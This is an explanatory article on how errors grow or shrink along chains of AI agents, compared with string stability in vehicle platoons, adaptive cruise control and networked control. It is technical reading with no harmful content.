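# Error amplification along chains of interacting AI agents

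## How errors pass from one AI agent to the next

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, decides what to do with it, and then acts or writes without step-by-step human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Developers often place several agents in a sequence, called a chain or pipeline, in which each agent works from the output of the one before. An error that enters a chain can shrink, persist, or grow as it passes from agent to agent, and growth at each step is called amplification. Long before language models existed, control engineers studied the same problem in lines of vehicles, where light braking at the front can force drivers far behind to brake hard.

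Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent copies figures from company filings, an analyst agent computes ratios and yearly changes from them, a writer agent turns the results into a narrative, and a reviewer agent checks the text for internal consistency. In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst computes a yearly rise of 8.3 percent from the false figure. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no access to the filings, finds that the numbers agree with one another and approves the report.

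To see how often this happens, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output, across 140 questions, and let the chain run with no checks. The matching program found 96.8 percent of the planted numbers at the researcher stage, 92.2 percent after the analyst, 65.9 percent after the writer and 60.7 percent in the final report. (The series starts below 100 because the program missed some figures that were written in another unit.) About 95 percent of the errors survived the analyst, 71 percent of those survived the writer, and 92 percent of those survived the reviewer. A number may disappear without being corrected, because a short narrative has room for only some of the analyst's figures. A writer agent can drop the $71.2 billion, for example, and keep the 8.3 percent.

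### Inherited and fresh errors

Each handoff from one agent to the next is a hop. The analyst's 8.3 percent is an inherited error because the analyst calculated it from a wrong input. An analyst that divided two correct figures wrongly would add a fresh error. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, make the same distinction with a test. They class an agent as a noise origin if its output varies even when all its inputs stay identical, and as a propagator otherwise.

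The agent with the worst output may only be passing on another agent's mistake, so anyone who wants to repair a chain needs to distinguish the errors an agent introduces from those it inherits. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled one agent and then tried to identify it from the outputs. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was correct 43 percent of the time. Their own model, which accounts for the change each agent inherits from those upstream, was correct 77 percent of the time.

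An agent can adopt another agent's error even when it has the evidence to reject it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff in which one agent drafts an answer and a second agent, which has its own evidence, gives the final one. Without the draft, the second agent answered 2,667 cases correctly. With the draft, it got 297 of those (11.1 percent) wrong, and the share reached 32 percent in the worst combination of model and test set. Gong and colleagues inspected 82 of the changed answers and found that 77 repeated the draft's specific error rather than introducing a new one. The effect persisted when the second agent answered first and saw the draft afterwards. However, the drafts also corrected many answers that the second agent would have got wrong alone, so cutting the link between the agents is a poor remedy.

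### Gain and the three regimes

The gain of a link between two agents is the size of an error after it crosses the link divided by its size before. Nilayam and Nayak estimate it by comparing two runs that differ in what one upstream agent supplied and dividing the difference in the receiver's output by the difference in its input. They call a link an amplifier if the average ratio is above 1 and an absorber if it is below 1. The gains along a path multiply, so two links with gains of 2 and 0.5 leave an error at its original size.

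The gain depends on whether the error is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose a company has revenue of $70 billion and true costs of $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports costs of $71.2 billion. The analyst subtracts and finds a loss of $1.2 billion instead of a profit of $6.9 billion. The error is $8.1 billion both before and after the subtraction, so the gain in dollars is exactly 1. In relative terms, a 13 percent error in costs becomes a 117 percent error in profit, a gain of about 9.

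With a constant gain g and a constant fresh error d at every hop, the error e follows a simple recursion:

e(k+1) = g·e(k) + d

Here e(0) is the error that enters the chain and e(k) the error after k hops. After two hops the error is g²·e(0) + g·d + d. The newest fresh error is still at its original size, the one before it has passed through one hop, and so on back to the start. Adding up this geometric series for n hops gives

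e(n) = gⁿ·e(0) + d·(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

for any g other than 1, and e(0) + n·d when g equals 1. The table shows the rounded result for an initial error of 1, a fresh error of 0.1 and ten hops.

| Gain g | Left of the initial error | Built up from fresh errors | Total after 10 hops | In a longer chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.55 | settles at 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | rises by 0.1 per hop |
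| 1.2 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 8.8 | grows without limit |

At g = 0.8, the initial error has almost vanished after ten hops, but the total error settles at d/(1 − g) = 0.5, where each hop removes as much error as it adds. A chain that starts with a perfect input climbs to the same 0.5, so better source data cannot lower this level in a long chain. Halving the fresh error d added at each hop would halve it, and so would cutting the gain g from 0.8 to 0.6.

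The floor also makes short chains hard to interpret. At g = 0.95 the floor is 2, and a chain that starts with an error of 1 reaches only about 1.4 after ten hops. The error rises at every hop, even though each hop shrinks the error it inherits. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) compares each agent's error score with the previous agent's, and calls a negative relative change attenuation, a near-zero change preservation and a positive change amplification. These terms describe the outcome fairly, but a positive change does not establish a gain above 1. With g = 0.8 and d = 0.1, an error of 0.2 becomes 0.26. This 30 percent rise comes entirely from new error, because the inherited error shrinks to 0.16.

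The recursion assumes that all fresh errors push in the same direction. If they are random, independent and as often positive as negative, they partly cancel, and their variances (the averages of their squares) add instead. At g = 1, ten random errors with a typical size of 0.1 then add up to about 0.32, compared with 1 if they all have the same sign. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) derives this squared form for the successive reasoning steps of a language model, with one term for the growth of the initial error and another for accumulated noise. Random signs lower the totals, but the boundary stays at g = 1.

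### When an answer is either right or wrong

Many studies of agent chains record only whether an output is correct. Let w(k) be the probability that the output of agent k is wrong. Let a be the chance that an agent makes a new error on correct input, and b the chance that its output is still wrong when its input was wrong. Then

w(k+1) = a·(1 − w(k)) + b·w(k)

A common estimate of a long chain's reliability is one agent's reliability raised to the power of the number of agents. If each agent is right 98 percent of the time, a chain of twenty is right 0.98²⁰ = 67 percent of the time and wrong 33 percent of the time. This is the case b = 1, in which no agent repairs an inherited error. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives the same formula for agents under attack, assuming independent errors, the same error rate for every agent, and no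 later correction. Maloyan also shows that the formula gives only a coarse upper bound on the chance of error when later agents can repair some errors.

The share of wrong outputs depends heavily on b. With a still at 0.02 and b at 0.5, the share levels off at a/(1 − b + a), or 3.8 percent. It already reaches 3.7 percent by the fifth agent, so a chain of twenty is hardly worse than a chain of five. With b at 0.9, it levels off at about 17 percent.

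Good evidence for this recursion comes from single models that revisit their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, write it in terms of accuracy, estimate the two probabilities from one round of review, and predict the later rounds. Their predictions were close to the observed accuracy over five rounds for eight models on a range of standard tests. When they varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy converged to the same value, as the formula requires. *MarkovScale* (2026) reaches the same solution by treating right and wrong as the two states of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. A Markov simulation in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) came within 0.38 percent of the observed accuracy at the tenth turn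 for one model and within 3.76 percent for another. The recursion is harder to apply to a chain of agents with different jobs, because a and b may change from one hop to the next. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the survival rate went from 95 to 71 to 92 percent within three hops.

An agent can reject a wrong answer and replace it with a different wrong answer, so b can be higher than the chance that the agent overlooks an error. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) counted such cases in debates among three agents and in a model's reviews of its own work, treating any change of answer as a detection. When a model changed an answer, the new answer was wrong in 53 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the model, the test and the method. If an agent notices 40 percent of inherited errors and repairs a third of those, b is 0.87, and with a at 0.02 the plateau is 13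 percent. If the agent repaired every error it noticed, b would be 0.6 and the plateau just under 5 percent.

### Accumulation and amplification

The right-or-wrong model is a special case of the earlier recursion. It can be rearranged as w(k+1) = (b − a)·w(k) + a, where b − a is the gain and a is the fresh error. Since a and b are both probabilities, b − a cannot exceed 1, so this kind of chain cannot enter the regime in the table's last row. The share of wrong outputs can rise towards a ceiling, which is 100 percent in the worst case.

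*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that each agent adopts a false claim in a network where agents repeat it to several others over many rounds. While few agents hold the claim, the model is almost linear, so the expected number of agents holding it can grow by a roughly constant factor each round. Growth slows as fewer agents remain to adopt it.

An error can be amplified in the full sense only if it has a size, such as the severity of a mistake, the number of false claims in a text or the quantity in an order. One false cost figure can lead to a false growth rate, a false profit margin and a false explanation of both. Similarly, if a shop agent orders 10 units too many, a wholesaler agent might respond by ordering 15 too many, and a factory agent might then plan for 22 too many. All three outputs are wrong, so a count of wrong outputs shows no change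 along the chain, even though the excess more than doubles.

Nilayam and Nayak measure the two quantities separately and find that they can differ sharply. On one link in a commercial pipeline, a change in the upstream output raised the probability of a downstream change by 99 percentage points, yet the average gain was only 1.13. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore show that errors accumulate, but it cannot detect growth in the size of an error. A severity score that runs from 0 to 1, like the one Yu and colleagues use, can show a gain above 1 only while errors are well below the top of the scale.

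### Stability over time and stability along the chain

A developer can test a single agent by disturbing it once and watching whether the resulting error dies away. If it does, the agent is stable over time. This test doesn't show what happens to an error when the agent passes its output to a second agent, which then passes its own output to a third.

In a simple model, each agent in a row keeps a forecast and updates it daily. Each day, an agent's error becomes half of its own error from the day before, plus 0.6 times the previous day's error of the agent ahead of it. When an agent runs alone, any error halves daily and falls to about a thousandth of its original size in ten days. But if the first agent's error stays at 1, the second agent's error settles at 1.2, because half of 1.2 plus 0.6 is again 1.2. Each later agent's error settles a fifth higher than that of the agent ahead of it,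 reaching 1.44 at the third agent and about 6.2 at the eleventh, even though every agent's errors would die out if it ran alone.

Control engineers therefore distinguish plant stability from string stability. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) call a system plant stable if it returns to equilibrium when nothing outside disturbs it, and string stable if a disturbance at the head of a line shrinks by the time it reaches the tail. They drove seven car models with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front, and fitted equations to the results. Under the fitted equations, all seven were string unstable. In a road test with seven identical cars behind a leader, a disturbance of 6 miles per hour grew to 25, an average factor of about 1.2 per car.

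A good result on a short chain does not guarantee a good result on a longer one. *String Stability towards Leader thanks to Asymmetric Bidirectional Controller* (2016) points out that most design methods for lines of vehicles can guarantee a bounded response to a bounded disturbance, but the oscillations still get larger as engineers add vehicles. Formal string stability requires a single bound that holds for every length.

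Which mathematical test applies to a system of agents depends on whether the system has loops. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) represents the modules' influence on one another as a matrix and uses its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the spectral radius is below 1, the accumulated error converges. If an eigenvalue equals 1 or has an absolute value above 1, the error can grow without bound. This test is sound for systems with loops, where an error can return to an agent that has already handled it. In a one-way chain with a fixed number of agents, all the eigenvalues are zero whatever the gains, because no influence comes back. A chain that multiplies errors by 1.2 at each hop therefore passes the test, as does one that halves them. Determining what a chain does to an error requires multiplying the gains from the first agent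 to the last and seeing how the product changes as the chain gets longer.

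## String stability: when a line of vehicles damps a disturbance

A platoon is a group of vehicles that travel close together under automatic control. Short gaps let a road carry more traffic but leave little room for error, so designers need to know whether a small spacing error near the front stays small at the back. *String stability of interconnected systems* (Darbha, 1997) reviews early attempts at such control. Levine and Athans set the driving force of each vehicle from the positions and speeds of all the others, which requires a lot of data handling in a long line. Caudill and Garrard, and also Peppard, let each vehicle use only what it could measure about the one ahead. They found that at some frequencies each vehicle's spacing error was larger than its predecessor's.

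### A bound that holds for every length

Swaroop and Hedrick (1996), in *String Stability of Interconnected Systems*, gave the problem a general definition. (Swaroop and Darbha are the same person, under two orders of the name.) In a string-stable line, if all the vehicles start close enough to their intended motion, they all stay within a common limit for all time. Let x_i(t) be the deviation of vehicle i from its intended position and speed at time t, and let N be the number of vehicles behind the leader. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, for every N,

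if max |x_i(0)| < δ, then max |x_i(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0

where each maximum runs over all the vehicles in the line.

The designer has to choose δ before knowing N. Suppose that each car passes on 1.2 times the error of the car ahead, and that no error may exceed one metre. Over ten hops, the initial error can be as large as 16 centimetres. Over fifty hops, the limit falls to about a tenth of a millimetre. It keeps shrinking towards zero as the line grows, so no positive δ works for every length. This line would pass the test if δ could depend on N.

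Swaroop and Hedrick also derived "weak coupling" conditions that guarantee string stability, including for nonlinear systems. Darbha states them as a theorem with two main requirements. First, each vehicle must return to its intended motion exponentially fast when the vehicles ahead of it have no error. Second, a change in the state of the vehicles ahead must alter the vehicle's motion by at most a fixed multiple of that change. If the multiples are small enough, even an infinite line is string stable, and it remains so after small changes to the equations.

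The simplest case is a line in which each deviation follows

dx_i/dt = −a·x_i + l·x_(i−1)

Here a is how strongly a vehicle corrects itself, and l is how strongly the vehicle ahead influences it. If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant error of 1, the follower settles at an error of l/a, so the line damps errors when l is smaller than a. The forecasting agents described earlier fail the corresponding test because each agent's influence on the next is 0.6, and it would need to be below 0.5. In traffic, weak coupling makes short gaps unsafe, because each car responds only weakly to the car ahead.

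The 1996 definition concerns errors that are present at the start. On a real road, wind, slopes and engine faults disturb every vehicle throughout the journey. Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons subject to disturbances*, therefore added a disturbance w_i at each vehicle and required that, for every N,

max |x_i(t)| ≤ β(max |x_i(0)|, t) + σ(max ‖w_i‖)

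The function β describes what remains of the initial errors and shrinks to zero with time. The function σ limits the effect of the continuing disturbances and depends only on the largest of them. Adding more vehicles, each with its own disturbance, must not raise the bound.

Checking this for a whole line is laborious, but Besselink and Johansson proved that a test on single vehicles is enough. Suppose each vehicle's error is at most the sum of three terms: γ times the largest past error of the vehicle ahead, a contribution from its own starting error that fades over time, and a limited contribution from its own disturbance. Then the line meets the definition whenever γ is below 1. If each vehicle's disturbance adds at most d to its error, the long-run error stays within d/(1 − γ), the same level at which the error in an agent chain with a gain below 1 settles.

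### The gain test for linear vehicles

A system is linear if doubling a disturbance doubles the response and the responses to separate disturbances add up. Engineers can then split any disturbance into sine waves and follow each one down the line separately. A transfer function G(s) describes one hop. Replacing s with jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is a frequency in radians per second, gives a complex number whose magnitude |G(jω)| is the gain at that frequency. In a line of identical cars, the gain after n hops is |G(jω)|ⁿ, so a uniform bound requires

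|G(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency ω

A line of vehicles is not string stable if each car amplifies disturbances at even one frequency. A gain of 1.05 per car is hard to notice between two cars, but after fifty cars it makes a wave more than eleven times as large.

The gain of a hop therefore depends on how quickly the disturbance varies. A car may pass on a permanent shift unchanged, amplify a slow oscillation and suppress a fast one. An experimenter who introduced a constant error and measured it further down the line would find a gain of 1 and could miss the instability. This dependence matters for AI agents that exchange outputs repeatedly, such as those that place weekly orders. An agent chain that runs once per task has no oscillation over time, so its gain is closer to the single number used in the earlier recursion.

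The frequency test limits an error's total energy over time, but the error's peak may still grow along the line. Hedrick and Swaroop (1994), in *Dynamic Coupling in Vehicles Under Automatic Control*, used a stricter test for peaks, which matter more for collisions. They measured the area under the absolute value of a hop's response to a very short pulse. If that area is at most 1, no disturbance can make the next spacing error peak higher than the one before it. The area is never smaller than the gain at any frequency, so a line that passes this test also passes the frequency test.

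### Why a fixed distance amplifies some disturbances

Early analyses found string instability in particular controllers. *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, 2004) proved that it affects every linear controller that keeps a constant distance using only the gap to the car ahead. The proof assumes that all the cars and controllers are identical.

Let e_i be the spacing error of car i, meaning its actual gap minus the intended one. The controller K(s) converts this error into a command, and the car's dynamics H(s) convert the command into a position. Car i's position is therefore H·K·e_i, measured from its starting point. The spacing error is the difference between the positions of two neighbours, so e_i = H·K·e_(i−1) − H·K·e_i. Solving for e_i gives

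e_i = T(s)·e_(i−1), with T(s) = H(s)K(s) / (1 + H(s)K(s))

This T is the hop transfer function. Control engineers call it the complementary sensitivity function, and it appears in almost every feedback loop.

The controller commands a car's acceleration, and position is acceleration integrated twice, so H grows without limit as the frequency approaches zero. T(0) is therefore exactly 1, which means each follower eventually copies a permanent shift in full. At very high frequencies a car cannot move fast enough to follow, so T falls towards zero.

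For any stable loop of this kind, T must also satisfy an integral constraint:

∫ ln|T(jω)| dω/ω² ≥ 0, taken over all frequencies from 0 to infinity

The logarithm is positive at frequencies where the hop amplifies and negative where it damps. Since T falls towards zero at high frequencies, the integral has a negative part. The integral as a whole cannot be negative, so it must also have a positive part, which means |T| exceeds 1 at some frequency. A designer can retune the controller to move the amplification to other frequencies or spread it over a wider band, but cannot remove it.

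Braking shows the cause more directly. Suppose a car slows from 30 to 28 metres per second. The car behind reacts a little late, so it briefly travels faster than the car ahead and loses, say, 3 metres of its gap. To regain that distance, it must drive below 28 metres per second for a while. The next car then has to respond to a larger drop in speed, and must slow even further.

In an example by Seiler and colleagues, the cars' engines and brakes respond with a small delay, and T peaks at 1.21 at a frequency of 0.93 radians per second. They simulated six cars with intended gaps of 5 metres while the leader accelerated to 20 metres per second over 12 seconds. The cars farthest from the leader had the largest peak spacing errors. The engine and brake commands grow by the same factor T, so in a longer line either the rear cars reach the limits of their engines and brakes or two cars collide.

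The result does not require identical cars. Middleton and Braslavsky (2010), in *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control*, applied the integral to the transfer function from the first vehicle to the last, which let them include mixed vehicles and controllers that use information from several cars ahead. They still found exponential growth, provided that the controllers' high-frequency response and settling time stay within fixed limits. They also note that irrigation channels and supply chains have closely related dynamics; in supply chains the growth is known as the bullwhip effect.

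The proof does not cover nonlinear controllers, because they have no single transfer function. However, a smooth nonlinear controller behaves almost linearly when disturbances are small, so the result still approximately applies to it in that case. The proof does not cover language-model agents either, and no law of motion forces their T(0) to equal 1. The gain test applies to them only to the extent that an experimenter can measure a stable gain, and the integral constraint does not apply without further assumptions.

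### A worked example

Take a car whose acceleration the controller sets directly. For each metre by which the gap is too long, the car accelerates by 1 metre per second squared, and for each metre per second at which the gap is widening, it accelerates by another 1. Then H(s) = 1/s² and K(s) = s + 1, and the hop becomes

T(s) = (s + 1)/(s² + s + 1)

The squared gain is

|T(jω)|² = (1 + ω²)/(1 − ω² + ω⁴)

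The gain of T exceeds 1 at every frequency between zero and √2, about 1.41 radians per second. It peaks at about 1.468 when ω² = √3 − 1, or ω ≈ 0.86. An oscillation at that frequency has a period of about 7.3 seconds and grows by a factor of 1.468¹⁰, or about 46, over ten hops. For this T the integral is exactly zero, because the part above √2 cancels the contribution of about +0.85 from the part below it.

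A time headway removes the amplification. The car no longer keeps a constant distance but one that grows with its own speed, at h metres for each metre per second. In Farnam and Sarlette (2018), in *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller*, the designer first chooses the controller for a constant distance and then divides it by 1 + hs, which softens quick reactions. The hop becomes

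T(s)/(1 + hs)

Its gain stays at or below 1 if h² is at least (|T(jω)|² − 1)/ω² at every frequency. In this example, that expression equals (2 − ω²)/(1 − ω² + ω⁴). Its maximum is 2.155, at ω ≈ 0.52, so h must be at least √2.155 ≈ 1.47 seconds. The peak gain is also 1.47, but only by coincidence. The table compares a constant distance with a slightly longer headway of 1.5 seconds.

| Frequency (radians per second) | Length of one oscillation | Gain per hop, constant distance | After ten hops | Gain per hop, headway of 1.5 s | After ten hops |
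|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 s | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 s | 1.24 | 8.6 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.86 | 7.3 s | 1.47 | 46 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 1.41 | 4.4 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 2.1 s | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 0.08 | almost 0 |

The headway works because it shortens the follower's intended gap when traffic slows. With a headway of 1.5 seconds, slowing from 30 to 28 metres per second shortens that gap by 3 metres. A follower that lost 3 metres by reacting late is therefore already at the right distance and does not need to drive more slowly than the car ahead.

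In the integral, the factor 1 + hs contributes −πh/2, so the total may now be negative. Even a small headway makes some damping possible, but it may not be enough to bring the gain below 1 at every frequency. At h = 1 second, the example still amplifies slow oscillations.

### Ways out and what they cost

Headways reduce the capacity of a lane. At 30 metres per second, a headway of 1.47 seconds adds 44 metres to every gap. If cars are 5 metres long and would otherwise keep 5 metres apart, capacity falls from 10,800 to about 2,000 cars an hour. A shorter headway still slows the growth of a disturbance, but Middleton and Braslavsky showed that, under their conditions, the growth remains exponential when the average headway is below a critical value.

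Headway control can also be awkward for heavy trucks. With a constant distance or headway, successive trucks change speed at different points on the road. When the leader slows on a climb, a following truck may have to hold a higher speed on the same slope, and it may not have the engine power to do so. Besselink and Johansson instead made each truck reproduce the path of the truck ahead after a fixed delay, so all the trucks pass a given point at the same speed. Their controller keeps this spacing and meets their definition of string stability.

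A headway also requires each car to measure its speed relative to the road, not just relative to the car ahead. Air resistance can have a similar effect to a headway, because it opposes a car's own speed whatever its neighbours do. In *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018), Farnam and Sarlette observe that relying on drag conflicts with the aim of saving fuel, and that how accurately real vehicles could measure absolute speed remains an open question.

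How much a headway achieves depends on the version of string stability. A suitable headway satisfies the weaker version, which requires that a single disturbance not produce an unbounded error at any car. A stronger version requires a bound on the sum of all the cars' squared errors. Farnam and Sarlette proved that no headway meets it if the controller has a bounded response to a constant error. The gain at zero frequency is still 1, so a very slow disturbance at the leader causes an equal error at every car, and the sum grows with the number of cars. A controller that also responds to the accumulated past error can meet the stronger version, but that may be unnecessary for many purposes. In their paper on strong string stability, Farnam and Sarlette showed that a simpler headway controller keeps each car's error bounded even when every car has its own disturbance, and they consider this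 requirement more practical.

Another remedy is to broadcast the leader's motion to every car. In their example, Seiler and colleagues based half of the control action on the distance from the leader and half on the gap ahead. This halved the hop function, lowering its peak from 1.21 to 0.605. Disturbances at every frequency now shrink at each hop, while the intended distance stays constant. By their formula, the whole line's response to disturbances cannot exceed about five times a single car's response to its own disturbance, whatever the length of the line.

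If each car followed only the lead car, errors would not propagate along the line. But this would be dangerous, because a car would not react to the shrinking gap if the car directly ahead braked unexpectedly. Each car therefore needs both the leader's signal and the latest information from the car directly ahead. In an agent pipeline, the nearest equivalent is to give every agent, including a final reviewer, the source documents along with the previous agent's output.

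Simulations by Hedrick and Swaroop show how much a broadcast from the lead car can help when a design is imperfect. In theory, their controller without leader data prevented an error at one car from affecting the next. But in a five-car simulation with a more realistic engine and tyres, spacing errors grew towards the back, and a processing delay of 0.05 seconds made the growth worse. When every car also received the leader's speed and acceleration, the errors shrank along the line despite the delay and the simplified model.

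A broadcast needs a radio network whose range grows with the platoon. Each car could instead calculate its distance from the leader by adding its own gap to the distance it receives from the car ahead. But Farnam and Sarlette proved that, if the exact behaviour of the radio link is uncertain, local communication of this kind cannot provide even the weaker form of string stability without absolute speed. The result does not depend on noise in the link, which the next section covers. Cars that use a headway can still benefit from local messages, which may allow a shorter headway.

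A disturbance grows more slowly, but still grows, when each car responds to traffic a limited distance beyond its predecessor. In the examples of Middleton and Braslavsky, the disturbance grew by 0.88 decibels per car (a factor of about 1.11) when each car responded only to its predecessor, and by 0.312 decibels (about 1.04) when it responded to the two cars ahead. After fifty cars, the disturbance would be about 160 times its original size in the first case and 6 times in the second. A small growth rate may be tolerable if a platoon will never exceed a known length.

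A car can respond to the gap behind it as well as the gap ahead without using a radio. However, Seiler and colleagues proved that if each car gives equal weight to both gaps, the total effect of disturbances at all the cars still grows without limit as the line gets longer, for a broad class of controllers. In a simulation by Middleton and Braslavsky, such a line only mildly amplified a disturbance at the leader, but longer lines took much longer to settle.

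Designers can also give the cars unequal controllers, so that their gains do not all peak at the same frequency. Middleton and Braslavsky built a string-stable example in which one controller setting depended on the car's place in line. The line settled very slowly, and the accumulated error grew with the square of its length. Each car also needed data on its position, which is a complication when vehicles join or leave. Some other designs of this type need controllers that become stronger towards the back. With the same limits on controller strength and settling time, a line with only ordinary variety among its vehicles is still string unstable.

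### Cruise control on real roads

Adaptive cruise control in ordinary cars uses a headway and no radio, so a manufacturer could make it string stable. Gunter and colleagues tested whether two manufacturers had done so in the seven 2018 car models mentioned earlier. In most tests, one car followed another that held steady speeds, alternated between two speeds or braked briefly. Satellite receivers recorded positions and speeds over more than 1,200 miles of driving.

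The researchers fitted the same equation to each car at its shortest and longest following settings. In this equation, acceleration depends on the gap error and the speed difference, both measured after a delay. All fourteen fitted versions were string unstable, including those with headways of about two seconds. This result depends on how well the equation approximates the cars' software, which the researchers could not inspect. Their eight-car road test supports the result, but only for one model at its shortest setting. In a simulation using the fitted equation, the disturbance grew from 6 to 21 miles per hour, but on the road it reached 25. The last car slowed below 25 miles per hour, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which then switched off.

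The rate of growth varied widely between car models. In simulations of the same braking event, the system in one car at its shortest setting switched off in any platoon longer than four vehicles, while the system in a hybrid car stayed on in platoons of up to fifteen. All the models eventually failed in longer lines.

A long headway does not compensate for a controller that responds too weakly. A separate study of a 2015 luxury electric sedan, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, fitted a similar equation without the delay. It sets the acceleration to k₁ times the gap error plus k₂ times the speed difference. For this equation the gain test reduces to

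k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

At the car's longest headway setting, k₁ was 0.0131, k₂ was 0.269 and the headway h was 1.69 seconds, so the left side of the stability condition is only 0.95. With the same weak responses, the car would need a headway of about 3.4 seconds to meet the condition.

This car also shows how an unstable line can appear stable. At the longest setting, the fitted equation amplified only oscillations with periods longer than about 53 seconds, by at most 0.386 decibels, or 4.5 percent, per car. At the shortest setting, it amplified those with periods longer than about 18 seconds, by up to 1.25 decibels, or 15 percent. Gunter and colleagues then simulated a braking event recorded on the road. A line of fifteen cars at the longest setting damped it, because the event consisted mostly of faster changes. In lines of more than about thirty cars, the slow part grew enough to make the disturbance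 larger than it was at the start.

A short test of any chain can mislead in the same way if some kinds of error shrink at each hop and others grow slowly.

Neither study compared cruise control with human drivers, who may be worse, so unstable cruise control might still improve traffic.

### One damping car among human drivers

Human drivers produce stop-and-go waves even on a road without junctions or lane changes. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether a single car could remove them. They placed 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long and told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. Waves formed in all three experiments. One car then held a speed close to the traffic's average, dropping below that speed only when the gap ahead became too short. The varying gap absorbed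 the changes in speed.

In the most successful run, automatic control reduced the standard deviation of speed by 80.8 percent, from 3.31 to 0.64 metres per second. Fuel use fell by 42.5 percent, and heavy braking fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per vehicle per kilometre. A trained human driver who followed a similar rule reduced the standard deviation by 49.5 percent. A controller that made its own estimate of the average speed reduced the standard deviation by 54.7 percent but also slightly reduced the flow of traffic.

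The waves returned when the automated car in the first run went back to normal driving, and also when the researchers raised its target speed from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, faster than the surrounding traffic. These reversals within one run are good evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement, although each method had only one run. A circular track favours the method because every wave comes back to the controlled car after passing at most 21 others, and nobody can overtake or cut in.

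A later test, on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022, lacked these advantages. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of the 100 automated vehicles in that experiment, a Toyota RAV4 in the morning rush hour. Roadside cameras tracked the traffic in all four lanes. As one wave passed, the variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the automated car and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind it, a reduction of 52 percent. In a lane without an automated car, the wave continued through the whole stretch.

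The improvement lasted for only about 600 metres behind the automated car before oscillations reappeared. Over the full 1,400 metres behind the car, the variance was 5 percent higher than over the 1,400 metres ahead. The comparison covers one wave and one car, and the traffic ahead may have differed in other ways. But the return of the oscillations is what one would expect if the drivers behind still amplify small changes in speed.

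Suppose that each human driver multiplies a wave by 1.2 and that the automated car reduces it to a fifth of its size. The automated car and eight human drivers together shrink the wave to 86 percent of its original size, but with a ninth human driver it ends up slightly larger than it started. One automated car for every eight human drivers would therefore keep the wave bounded in a line of any length, whereas one for every nine would only slow its growth.

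## Noisy, narrow and delayed links between agents

Most of the vehicle results above assume that each car has accurate and immediate information about the car ahead. A real communication link carries a limited number of bits, adds noise and takes time. Networked control, a branch of control engineering, studies how few bits and how much noise and delay a system can tolerate. Language-model agents usually communicate through text, such as a summary or a table of figures, which leaves out some of the information the sender had.

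### How many bits a correction needs

Suppose that an error multiplies by λ at every step unless a controller corrects it, and that the controller receives R bits about the error per step. Let e be the largest error that the controller cannot rule out. A message of R bits divides the range of possible errors into 2^R equal parts and identifies the right one. The controller subtracts the midpoint of that part, which leaves an error of at most e/2^R. This remainder grows by a factor of |λ| before the next message, and a fresh disturbance of at most d joins it:

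e(k+1) = (|λ|/2^R)·e(k) + d

This is the same recursion as for agent chains, with a gain of |λ|/2^R. The gain is below 1 only if R exceeds log₂|λ|, so bounding an error that doubles each step takes more than one bit per step. With one bit, each message halves the uncertainty, but it then doubles again, and the disturbances accumulate without limit. With two bits, the gain is 0.5 and the uncertainty settles at 2d.

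No cleverer code can get below this threshold. Nair and Evans, and separately Tatikonda and Mitter, proved this in the early 2000s in what engineers call the data-rate theorem. It covers linear systems with several modes, which are independent patterns of error, each with its own growth factor λᵢ. The channel must carry

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

bits per step, where the sum runs over the unstable modes, those that grow without correction. Modes that shrink by themselves need no bits. If one pattern of error doubles each step and another grows by half, the channel needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits.

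The minimum rate is an average, so occasional messages are enough when the error grows slowly. An error that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step requires 0.26 bits per step. One yes-or-no signal every three steps is enough, because the error grows by a factor of only 1.73 between signals, but one every four steps is too few because the error more than doubles. A delay does not change the minimum rate, but it lets the error grow further before each correction arrives.

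The theorem describes an error that evolves over time in a loop. It also applies to a chain of agents if a supervisor sends a correction at each hop, but calculating the threshold for language-model agents requires first measuring a stable growth factor. The bits sent must still carry information about the error. A reviewer agent that approves every report sends no such information, however long its comments are. The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had no access to the company filings, so it could send very little information about a wrong source figure.

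### Noise on every link

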